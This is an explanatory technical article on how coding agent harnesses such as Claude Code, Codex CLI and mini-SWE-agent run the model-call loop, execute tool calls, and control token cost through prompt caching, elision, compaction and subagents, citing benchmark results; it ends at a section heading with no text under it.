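# Coding agent harnesses: how programs that call a language model in a loop manage context, memory files and iteration

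## What a coding harness is

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary computer program called the harness. The user describes a task in plain language, such as a bug to fix, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. The model only produces text. The harness prepares the text that the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests, and calls the model again with the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses that programmers can run from a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer.

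### One call to the model

Each use of the model is a model call, which engineers also call an inference. The model call takes in a text and returns a continuation of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's account of its own harness, describes the stages of a call. Software turns the input text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns these back into text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software draws from them, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

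The model keeps nothing from a call after it ends. If a user follows up with "make it shorter", the model can't tell what "it" refers to unless the calling program sends the earlier exchange again. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call Claude directly, the program normally sends the full conversation with every request. A programmer can also write the earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. Anthropic is testing an option that keeps the conversation on its servers for up to an hour after its last use, so that the program sends only the new messages. This changes where the text is stored between calls, but the model still starts each call with no memory of the last.

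A token is the unit in which models read and write text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. The US Declaration of Independence comes to 1,695 tokens. In OpenAI's example, "red" in the middle of a sentence and "Red" at the start of one are different tokens. Model providers charge by the token for both input and output, so resending a long conversation means paying for the old part again at every call, though often at a reduced rate.

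The context is everything the model receives in one call, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens that the input and output can total. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, and a single reply can use up to 128,000 of them. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Agents can fill even that, because every file the model reads and every line of command output takes up space, as do the tool descriptions and the model's own written reasoning. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request.

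A tool call is structured text, output by the model, that specifies an action for the harness to take, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness sends the model a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. Codex CLI's "shell" tool, for instance, accepts a command, the folder in which to run it and a time limit. To read a project's README, the model outputs the tool's name and the command `cat README.md`. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Other code has to read the request, execute it and put the result into the input of the next call. Anthropic's servers do this for a few tools, such as web search, while the harness does it for commands and file edits on the user's computer.

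### The jobs of the harness

A harness's first job is to build the model's input. Codex CLI precedes the user's message with general instructions, the tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. Claude Code also adds notes during a session, for example when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk.

When the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs it, usually after some checks. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes a small teaching harness that checks whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve the action and whether the file lies inside the project. The harness doesn't run a call that fails a check. One user request can lead to a series of calls. In an example from *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides,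 a user asks Codex to fix the handling of empty search queries and run the relevant checks. In response, the harness starts six processes, including a text search, a type checker and two test runs.

A harness also has to enforce permissions, since a program that can run any command can delete a project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks each tool call against a list of rules. It looks first for a rule that forbids the call, then for one that requires it to ask the user, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. A user can let the harness run the project's tests without asking and still require approval for everything else. In one mode, a second model reviews the actions in the user's place, and in another, the agent may read and plan but not edit the source files. Codex CLI has a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach, but it covers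 only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to supply their own safeguards.

The harness builds each new input from the history, a growing record of messages, tool calls and results. It also trims the history, which would otherwise exceed the context window on a long task.

Finally, the harness stores state, because the model cannot. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's disk, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. When a user resumes a conversation, the harness reads that file and sends its contents to the model. The harness also copies each file before the agent edits it, so the user can undo the change.

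*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, gives a different list of six components. They include the control loop, which determines when to call the model again and when to stop, and a layer that checks the work. The survey represents the agent as a pair, ⟨*M*, *H*⟩, where *M* is the model and *H* is the harness.

Sources disagree on whether "harness" and "scaffold" mean the same thing. Anthropic uses them interchangeably. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), separates them. It defines the scaffold as what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness as the code that runs the loop. The glossary also gives a broader usage, in which the harness is everything in the agent except the model. The broader sense is the one that matters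 for comparing harnesses, because a new harness usually comes with new instructions. "Agent" usually means the model and the harness together, though Raschka uses it for the loop around the model.

### Neighbouring things with similar names

Product names make it easy to confuse the harness with the model. Claude Code is a harness, Claude is a family of models, and the user chooses which of them the harness calls. Anthropic's *Claude Code model configuration* lists fifteen choices, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Typing `/model` switches models in the middle of a session. One setting, described in Anthropic's *Model configuration*, has Claude Code call an Opus model to draw up a plan and then a Sonnet model to carry it out.

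A user can swap either the model or the harness, but some combinations work better than others. Opus 5.5 works only with recent versions of Claude Code. Anthropic has also trained its models on the exact format of certain tools, including those for running commands and editing text, and reports that the models use these more reliably than homemade equivalents.

Like a harness, a plain chat interface keeps the conversation and sends it back to the model with each new message, but it has no access to the project. When the model suggests a command, the person has to copy it into a terminal, run it and paste any error message back into the chat. A harness does these steps automatically. Raschka thinks, without a measurement to support it, that this helps explain why Claude Code or Codex can feel much more capable than the same model in a chat window. Many chat products now have tools too, so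 the difference has become one of degree.

Developers can also build agents with a library, a package of ready-made code for their own programs. Unlike a harness, which is a finished program that a user can start, a library does nothing until somebody writes an application around it. Anthropic's Agent SDK has features of both. It is a library, but it includes a copy of Claude Code and runs the same loop, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

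An evaluation harness, unlike a coding harness, tests models and adds up their scores. An early example is *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation* (2021), from the research group EleutherAI, whose files carry the name "lm-evaluation-harness". According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the evaluation harness hands out the tasks, records the steps and grades the results, while the agent harness enables the model to act. When a coding agent is tested on a benchmark, the evaluation harness starts the agent harness, which calls the model, so the score measures the model and the agent harness together.

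### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks matter most for comparing harnesses. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks where the agent's final work passes the benchmark's tests.

SWE-bench Verified gives the agent GitHub issues from popular Python projects, and a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. Anthropic reports that scores on it rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year, which leaves less room for differences between agents to show. SWE-bench Pro has harder problems that involve several files, and its designers took precautions against contamination, the risk that the solutions were in a model's training data. Terminal-Bench tests whole technical jobs in a terminal, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. ProgramBench requires the agent to write an entire program that behaves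 like an existing one.

### A short history

The idea behind these harnesses predates the products. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and receives the result of each action before continuing. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, ran a similar loop on open-ended goals. The user stated a goal, and the program repeatedly called the model to choose the next step. In 2024, SWE-agent applied the approach to real software projects. Its designers wrote special commands for searching and editing code because they thought a model needs a different interface from the one a human programmer uses. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that this interface matters, because redesigning it substantially improved the SWE-bench score without changing the model.

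Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released Codex CLI that April. Production harnesses now share the same basic loop, in which the program calls the model, runs the tools it requests, adds the results to the input and repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The two companies describe this loop in nearly the same way for their own products. Research systems vary more. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that seven used a ReAct loop as their main structure. The other six ranged from a fixed sequence of stages with no feedback between them to a search through a branching tree of candidate fixes. Eleven of the 13 combined more than one such pattern. The sample excludes Claude Code because Anthropic does not publish its source code.

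## The basic loop of model calls and tool results

Fixing a bug usually takes many model calls, and the inner loop is the part of the harness that links them. In the outline below, the preamble is the system prompt and the tool definitions, which the harness sends with every call:

```
history = [the user's task]
repeat:
    reply = call_model(preamble + history)
    append reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
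        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run the tool call
        append result to history
```

One pass through the loop is called a step. One reply can contain several tool calls, so the code has a second loop inside the first to handle them. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of harness components, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 142 steps and 182 tool calls per task on ProgramBench. If a command fails, the harness appends the error message like any other result, and the model can try something else in the next step. Real harnesses also stop when they reach a limit on steps, time or money.

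Most of the agents in Rombaut's sample use an ordinary `while` loop for this. Cline, a coding agent used inside a code editor, instead has a function that calls itself at every step, which has the same effect.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a small Python project has a function `average` that crashes on an empty list. One of the project's tests covers that case and fails, and the user asks the agent to fix the bug. A run might go like this:

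| Step | Messages sent with the preamble | Model's output | Result the harness appends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the task) | Run `pytest` | 1 failed, 11 passed; division by zero in `stats.py`, line 2 |
| 2 | 3 | Read `stats.py` | The text of the file, including `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` |
| 3 | 5 | Replace that line with `return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0` | Confirmation of the edit |
| 4 | 7 | Run `pytest` | 12 passed |
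| 5 | 9 | "Fixed: `average` now returns 0 for an empty list." | None, because there is no tool call |

Each of the first four steps adds two messages to the history, the model's tool call and the result. Codex CLI adds a third item, the model's reasoning, according to Bolin. The reasoning is encrypted, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it when Codex sends it back with the next request. Codex also gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it in the result, so the model can match the two.

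The model keeps nothing between calls, so step 3 works only because the harness resends the earlier steps. Many harnesses have an editing tool that takes the exact passage to replace and the new text. The model can copy the old line correctly because the file's text, from step 2, is in its input. If the harness left that result out, the model would have to guess the line, and the edit would fail if the guess was off by a character.

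The model also can't check whether a result is true, except by making further tool calls. Rombaut found an example in Agentless, a bug-fixing program from the University of Illinois. When Agentless uses an Anthropic model, it offers an editing tool that returns "File is successfully edited" whatever the model asked for. No file has changed at that point, because Agentless collects the requested edits and applies them afterwards.

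If the user replies to the final message, the loop starts again with the same history, which still includes the bug fix even if the new question is unrelated.

### What the repetition costs

The five calls in the table sent 25 messages in total, although the finished history has only ten. The gap widens quickly in longer runs. Let *P* be the number of tokens in the preamble, including the user's task, and suppose that each step adds *g* tokens to the history. The first call reads *P* tokens, the second *P* + *g*, the third *P* + 2*g*, and call number *k* reads *P* + (*k* − 1)*g*. Over *n* steps the model reads

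*nP* + *g*(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *nP* + *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with its square, so a run that is twice as long reads about four times as much history.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, report preambles and step counts that can go into the formula. They ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in several harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In Claude Code, which has a preamble of about 16,600 tokens, the model took 104 steps per task on average. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a preamble of about 800 tokens, it took 141. With *g* set to a round 1,000 tokens, the totals are:

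| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, *P* | 16,600 | 800 |
| Steps, *n* | 104 | 141 |
| Preamble tokens read, *nP* | 1,726,400 | 112,800 |
| History tokens read, *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 5,356,000 | 9,870,000 |
| Total | 7,082,400 | 9,982,800 |

The harness with the tiny preamble uses 2.9 million more input tokens than Claude Code, because its 37 extra steps add more tokens than the smaller preamble saves. It would have used fewer if the model had finished within 118 steps. The preamble matters more for short tasks. In Claude Code, it makes up most of the input in runs of up to 34 steps, while the history makes up most of it in longer runs.

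A long result adds more tokens to a run's total the earlier it appears. If the model reads a 5,000-token file at step 10 of 104, the harness includes that file in each of the 94 later calls, which adds 470,000 tokens.

The value of *g* depends on both the model and the harness. For this model, Liu and Han measured 1,308 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,037 in mini-SWE-agent. These values give totals of 8.7 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.3 million for mini-SWE-agent, which is a narrower gap. The formula also gives too low a total when its inputs are averages, because the longest runs use disproportionately many tokens. Two runs of 52 and 156 steps average 104 steps, but with Claude Code's preamble they read an average of 8.4 million tokens, compared with 7.1 million for a single run of 104 steps. This probably explains much of a gap in Liu and Han's data for another model, GLM-5.3-Flash,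 where the averages for Claude Code imply about 58,000 input tokens per call but the measured figure was about 75,000.

The data in *Beyond the Model* show the same steep growth on other tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max took 104 steps per ProgramBench task and read 4.0 million tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 142 steps and read 10.1 million. The 37% increase in steps explains only part of why DeepSeek's input was two and a half times as large. Solving the formula for *g* gives about 730 tokens added per step for the Qwen model and 990 for the DeepSeek model, which also made more tool calls per step.

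Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically. OpenAI's servers can store the earlier part of a conversation so that the harness sends only what is new, but Codex doesn't use this option. OpenAI prefers each request to be self-contained, partly because some customers don't allow it to store their data. Even with stored history, the model would have to take the whole conversation into account, and Bolin says that running the model usually costs far more than sending the data. The formula assumes that the harness never trims the history, but most product harnesses trim it on long tasks.

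### Prompt caching

Providers charge much less for the repeated part of the input if they have processed it recently. As a model reads its input, it computes intermediate results for each token, called key-value states, and uses them to process later tokens. A token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two inputs that begin with the same tokens have the same states for that shared beginning. The provider can save these states after the first call and load them for the second, which is called prompt caching. According to OpenAI's guide, the cache contains the states and not the text.

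The match must be exact and start at the first token. The model must process everything after the first difference again, even if the rest of the text is identical. The inner loop suits this well because it only adds to the end of the history, so each call's input begins with the whole input of the previous call.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 per million tokens written to the cache, and $0.20 per million tokens read from it. At these prices, the 7.1 million tokens of the Claude Code example would cost about $28 without caching. With caching, the provider processes and stores each token once, about 120,000 in all, and reads the other 7.0 million from the cache, so the input costs about $2. For the mini-SWE-agent example, the cost drops from about $40 to $2.70. These estimates assume that every call finds the previous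 one in the cache, and they exclude the price of output.

Caching doesn't change the number of tokens. Anthropic's servers report cached tokens separately, but these tokens still count as input, so the total in the example is still 7.1 million. They also take up as much of the context window as any other tokens.

According to Bolin, computation grows linearly with the number of tokens when the cache works, because the model processes each new token only once. Part of the bill still grows quadratically, because the user pays a little for every token at every call. In the Claude Code example, cache reads account for $1.39 of the $2 cost.

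*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching on web research tasks with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison runs prevented caching by putting a random identifier at the start of each input, so that no two inputs began alike. Caching lowered the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from the 10,000-token system prompt, while the histories were fairly short. In long coding runs, the history is longer than the system prompt, but it can be cached too. Liu and Han found that nearly all input tokens came from the cache in all three harnesses they compared.

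A small mistake in the harness can undo the saving. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten open-source agent programs. In 108 cases, the program gave no error message and still worked, but it ran more slowly and cost more. For example, PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, put the exact time at the start of the system prompt, so every call began differently and the cache never matched. The developer fixed this by including only the date. Another program, Hermes-Agent, reassembled its system prompt on every turn, which raised costs by roughly 75%.

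Codex also had a bug of this kind. It listed the external tools that users had connected in an inconsistent order, so the preamble kept changing. Today, if the user moves to another folder during a session, Codex appends a message with the new location and leaves the original message unchanged.

The cache also expires. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If the agent runs a ten-minute test suite, the next call must write the whole history to the cache again, at the write price. Keeping an entry for an hour raises that price to twice the ordinary input price. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default on its recent models. Trimming the history also adds cost, because it changes text that the cache already covers.

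### Who drives the loop

In the bug fix above, the model chose every action. It could have read the file before running the tests, or skipped the second test run. Other coding agents leave these choices to the user or to fixed code, and Rombaut calls this arguably the most fundamental difference between designs. His April 2026 taxonomy sorts the 13 agents by what he calls the loop driver.

In Aider, a program for editing code from the terminal, the user directs the work and the model has no tools. To fix `average`, the user would add `stats.py` to the conversation and describe the problem, and the model would write the edit as text for Aider to apply. Aider also gives the model a map of the project, which it builds by ranking files with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. After an edit, Aider can run the tests and send any errors back to the model, up to a set number of times.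 The model never searches for files itself, and if the user adds the wrong one, Rombaut counts that as the user's mistake.

In AutoCodeRover, fixed code sets the order of the work. If there are failing tests, the program can first rank methods by how often failing tests run them and how rarely passing tests do. `average` would probably rank near the top. The model then searches the project for up to 15 rounds with eight read-only tools. In the last stage, the program asks the model for a patch based on what the search found, but gives it no tools, so it can't go back to searching partway through the patch.

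The model chooses the next action in OpenHands and eight of the other agents, including SWE-agent, Codex CLI, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. At each step in OpenHands, the model picks a tool, such as a shell, a file editor or a web browser. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tests combinations of models and harnesses, also describes the model as selecting the actions in OpenHands, OpenCode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent.

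The categories overlap somewhat. AutoCodeRover's search stage is a loop in which the model chooses its own searches, so that stage looks model-driven on its own. Prometheus, the remaining agent, is a mixture in which code moves work between stages and the model selects tools within each stage. Rombaut didn't measure performance, so the taxonomy doesn't show which arrangement fixes more bugs.

Fixed code also controls Agentless, but there is hardly any loop. Agentless is a series of ten scripts that pass files to one another. For the `average` bug, the first calls would narrow the search from the project to `stats.py`, then to the function and the line. Agentless would then request 20 candidate patches, each in a separate call, and pick one by majority vote. Later stages send nothing back to earlier ones, so if the first script picks the wrong file, all 20 patches will be in the wrong place.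 In a model-driven loop, the model could look elsewhere after a failed test.

Agentless avoids this quadratic growth in input. Its calls have no shared history to resend, so total input grows only in proportion to the number of calls. Agentless argued that many tasks don't need an agent, and showed that a fixed pipeline could match or beat the agents of the time on SWE-bench. That result came from earlier, weaker models, which were presumably also worse at deciding what to do next.

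### A minimal harness and a full product

mini-SWE-agent is close to the pseudocode above. The team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent wrote it to find out whether an agent could be a hundred times simpler and still work nearly as well. According to PyPI's *Mini SWE Agent*, the project's page in the Python package index, the main class has about 100 lines of code. The developers think that much of the special equipment they built for SWE-agent in 2024 became unnecessary as models improved.

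mini-SWE-agent's only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. The model reads a file with `cat`, searches with `grep` and edits with `sed` or a short script. Rombaut found that all the model-driven agents can read, search, edit and execute code, and mini-SWE-agent does all four with bash. Each command runs in a new process, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command. To work in another folder, the model has to switch to it and run the work in a single command. Using a new process each time also makes the agent easy to run in a sandbox, because the harness doesn't have to keep a shell session open.

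The history is a plain list, and every step adds to it. A saved copy contains exactly the messages the model received, which helps with debugging and training other models. If the model's output has the wrong format, the harness adds a message about the error and continues.

Liu and Han's configuration data show how much more the two product harnesses in their experiment contain:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
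|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble (tokens) | 829 | 7,025 | 16,581 |
| Tools | Shell | Shell, file reading and editing, file and text search, web access, subtasks | Shell, file reading and editing, and others |
| When the history gets too long | The run stops | Removes old tool results and summarises | Summarises |

Codex CLI has more than 20 tools, by Rombaut's count. One lets the model search for more tools, and another lets it ask for wider access to the computer during a session. Codex can also have a second model rate the risk of a tool call from 0 to 100, and it blocks calls rated above 80. Such features matter more on a programmer's own machine than in a benchmark, where each task runs in a disposable container.

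A model can still use the shell heavily when it has a separate tool for each job. With GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code, the shell accounted for 68% of the tool results and the file reader for 30%. The average result was about the same size in all three harnesses, between 1,100 and 1,240 characters. The difference in input per call came mainly from the preamble and the model's own text, including its reasoning. Claude Code seems to keep the reasoning in the history, but Liu and Han inferred this from the token counts and didn't observe it directly.

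SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent as the common harness for comparing models because it adds so little of its own. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how version 1 extracted the command from the model's ordinary text. Version 2 uses the provider's tool-calling format instead, and SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

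## How the harness keeps the conversation within the context window

When the history outgrows the context window, a harness can stop the run, as mini-SWE-agent does, or shorten the history and carry on.

### Why harnesses trim

A long task can end early because the context window fills up. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), Nguyen, Cho and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2.7 up to 200 steps to speed up GPU code, using OpenHands with a 256,000-token window and no trimming. In 98% of the runs the agent filled the window early, at a median of 99 steps, and the finished code ran on average 1.3 times as fast as the baseline. With trimming, it ran on average 2.2 times as fast.

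Models may also do worse as the window fills, which engineers call context rot. The decline is clear in retrieval tests such as MRCR v2, in which a model must find eight specific items in a very long text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 92% with 256,000 tokens of text and 76% to 78% with a million, according to aigazine. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million.

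Finding an item in a text is easier than changing code that depends on several files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model is still reliable enough on a particular kind of work. It cites LONGCODEU, a 2025 test in which nine models' understanding of code got much worse beyond 32,000 tokens. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models doing web research gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before the window was full.

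Other tests of recent models found that longer input had little effect. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded the input for ARC-AGI puzzles with unrelated puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% with about 99,000 tokens of input and 42.0% with 791,000, a difference that could easily be chance. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), the average score on coding tasks fell from 83% to 23% as the tasks got deeper, while the typical input roughly doubled. Scores were also lower on deeper tasks among runs with similar input lengths, so the longer context doesn't explain the fall.

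Cost is a firmer reason to trim the conversation. *CTXAgent* (2026) reports two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, one with a million-token window and one with 200,000 tokens. The success rate was 96.6% in both, but the first run cost $17.04 and the second $7.20. For coding with current models, the main reasons to trim are the context limit and cost. Context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its context grows, depends on the model and the task.

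### The log and the context

A harness can trim what the model receives without deleting anything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an April 2026 post about its hosted agent service, distinguishes the session from the context window. The session is a log of everything that has happened in the run, and the harness only ever adds to it. For each model call, the harness builds a context out of the log:

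```
append each new message and result to log
context = preamble + trim(log)
reply = call_model(context)
```

In the simple loop of the previous section, the history served as both log and context. Anthropic separates them because nobody can know in advance which tokens a later step will need. If the harness has removed something important from the context, it can fetch that part of the log with `getEvents()`, for instance to reread the events just before an error. The log is also stored outside the harness, so a new copy of the harness can resume the session after a crash.

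The log protects the information, but somebody has to notice that a detail is missing before anything can bring it back.

### Shortening and removing tool results

Tool results are the obvious place to save space. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains Research found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. Nguyen and colleagues measured 56% in another harness, where tool calls made up another 28%. These calls can contain whole files that the model is writing.

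The simplest measure is to truncate long results before adding them to the history. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) used a harness that cuts every result at 24,000 characters, or about 6,000 tokens. If a test log is longer than that, the model can run a narrower command to see the rest. Truncation doesn't disturb the prompt cache, because the provider never received the full text.

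Elision removes a result once it is old. In the `average` bug fix, the model read `stats.py` at step 2. Many steps later, the harness could replace the file's text with a short stub. Fan and colleagues' stub gives the number of lines and characters removed, with an instruction to read the file or run the command again if needed. The tool call stays in the history, so the model can still see that it read `stats.py`. This works well for files, which are still on disk, but less well for the output of a test that the agent ran before changing the code, because running the test again may not reproduce it.

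Unlike truncation, elision invalidates the cache from the first new stub onwards. Harnesses can limit the cost by eliding in batches. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in OpenCode that keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool results and clears older ones only when this would free at least 20,000 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which drops the oldest turns as new ones arrive. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.7 cost 9% more with the sliding window than with no trimming.

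A harness can also store the removed results and let the model retrieve them. In Fan and colleagues' version, the stub contains an event number, which the model can pass to a tool called `recall_event` to get the original text. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a similar feature in Codex for its model GPT-6 Astra. When the context window fills, the model carries notes into the next window and can search earlier windows for messages and tool results that the notes leave out. The feature was experimental at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

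### Compaction

Compaction replaces older messages with a summary. When the history reaches a threshold, the harness makes a separate model call with the older messages and an instruction to summarise them. It then puts the summary where those messages were, and the same run continues. (In a context reset, by contrast, the harness discards the history and starts again from files.)

Fan and colleagues prompt the model for a summary of the user's goal, the files touched, progress so far, remaining work, errors and their fixes, the current state and the next step. If a summary already exists, the model updates it with the newer events. After several compactions, the first part of the run has therefore been summarised several times.

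Harnesses usually wait until the window is 90% to 95% full before summarizing the conversation, according to Salle and colleagues. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) calls this reactive compaction and contrasts it with periodic compaction, which happens after a set number of turns or tokens. Neither schedule depends on what the agent is doing, so a summary can interrupt it halfway through a repair. Rombaut found in the source code of open-source agents that OpenCode can use a cheaper model for the summary, and that another agent makes an extra model call to check whether the summary lost anything critical.

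Nguyen and colleagues shorten the conversation by deleting text instead of summarizing it. Their program keeps the system prompt, the task and the latest turns in full. From older turns it keeps only tool results of up to 500 characters, the first 300 characters of the model's reasoning and a short form of each tool call. At the next compaction it deletes those excerpts too. They argue that a mostly correct summary can be worse than an obvious gap, because the model proceeds as if it had everything it needs and doesn't reread the files.

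In Claude Code, GLM 5.3 Flash had a pass rate of 76.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with excerpts and 71.0% with Claude Code's own summaries, with the average peak context kept at about 45,000 tokens. Claude Code's default setting, with a 200,000-token window, reached 73.0%.

### Subagents

A subagent keeps bulky work out of the main history. The main agent makes a tool call with a task, such as finding every place in the project that uses `average`. The harness starts a second inner loop with its own history, which at first contains only that task. When the subagent finishes, the harness adds its final report to the main history as a tool result.

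Suppose the subagent reads 20 files of 5,000 tokens each and returns a report of 1,000 tokens. The main history grows by about 1,000 tokens instead of 100,000. If the main agent then takes another 50 steps, it reads almost 5 million fewer input tokens. The subagent still has to read the files, and it sends its own preamble with every call.

A subagent's report can leave things out, just as a summary can. The subagent also hasn't seen the conversation, so it may omit details that matter to the main agent. Nguyen and colleagues add that a model may need special prompting or training to decide when to use subagents. Salle and colleagues call subagents an alternative to compaction but leave comparing the two to future work.

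Harnesses with a fixed sequence of stages can save context by limiting what the model sees at each stage. In Rombaut's sample, Prometheus keeps separate messages for each stage, and AutoCodeRover shows the model at most three full results per search. Rombaut points out that this avoids the cost of generating summaries and the information lost in them, but the designer has to anticipate where the context will grow.

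### A staged policy, step by step

Fan and colleagues combine elision, recall and summaries in one policy with two thresholds, at 60% and 85% of the usable window. With 128,000 usable tokens, it works like this:

1. After each step, the harness adds the new messages to the history, along with any old result that the model has recalled.
2. It protects the system prompt and the task description, and also the most recent turns, up to 38,400 tokens but never fewer than two turns. Everything in between is the middle.
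3. If the history has reached 76,800 tokens, the harness stores the bulky tool results from the middle in files and leaves stubs in their place.
4. If the history is still at 108,800 tokens or more, the model summarises the oldest messages in the middle.

For an example, take a preamble of 4,000 tokens and steps of 1,000 tokens each, of which 800 are tool results. The protected recent part then covers 38 steps. Leaving out the small size of the stubs, the first three rounds of elision look like this:

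| Step | History before elision (tokens) | Removed | History after elision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 77,000 | 28,000 | 49,000 |
| 101 | 77,000 | 22,400 | 54,600 |
| 124 | 77,600 | 18,400 | 59,200 |

Each round of elision frees less space than the one before, because the model's own text stays in the history and builds up. From about step 212, the harness has to elide at every step. The history wouldn't reach the threshold for a summary until about step 372, but Fan and colleagues stop every run at 300 steps. If steps were twice as large, the first summary would come at about step 186.

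### Five policies and four window sizes

To find out what context management is worth, Fan and colleagues compared the staged policy with elision alone, elision with recall, summaries alone and no management. They used four models, three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Mistral Medium 3.5, and limited the window to 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens. The rest of the harness stayed the same. These are the pass rates on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the four models:

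| Policy | 32k | 64k | 96k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 10.0% | 34.3% | 45.2% | 48.1% |
| Elision | 44.9% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 50.8% |
| Elision with recall | 45.7% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Summaries | 46.3% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Staged | 45.7% | 49.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Average gain from management (points) | 35.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Context management helped a lot in the smallest window and very little in the largest. Most of the gain came from preventing overflow. Without management, 78.7% of runs overflowed at 32k tokens and 8.7% at 128k, while no managed run overflowed at any size. The unmanaged runs at 32k typically ended after 20 to 30 turns, when most agents were still looking for the bug. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gain from management fell from 9.5 points to 2.8 as the window grew.

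The choice among the four policies hardly affected the pass rate, and with any of them the models did about as well in a 64k window as in a 128k one. At 128k, managing the context raised the largest Nemotron model's pass rate from 59.8% to between 65% and 67%, but left Mistral's within about a point of its unmanaged score.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found the same trend with two versions of a harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One version scored higher when the window was small, but it lost most of that advantage as the window grew. At 262,144 tokens, it scored 0.3 points lower than the other version, with a 95% interval from 4.5 points lower to 3.9 points higher. With a million-token window, the conversations for many ordinary bug fixes would presumably never need trimming.

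The models rarely used recall. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no model called the tool. Average use fell from 0.54 calls per task with a 32k window to 0.007 with a 128k window. Elision with recall beat plain elision in 15 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three. The smallest Nemotron model used recall most, at 4.3 calls per task on Terminal-Bench with a 32k window, and scored 3.4 points lower with it than without it. These results are a reason for caution about designs that depend on the model to look things up, though none of these models is as strong as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's version adds notes and a search.

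The staged policy was the cheapest on average at every window size, because early elision avoided many summarization calls. But the researchers list only one input price and one output price. If they did not discount cached tokens, their figures leave out the main cost of elision. They also ran each task only once per setting.

### Removing old results or summarising them

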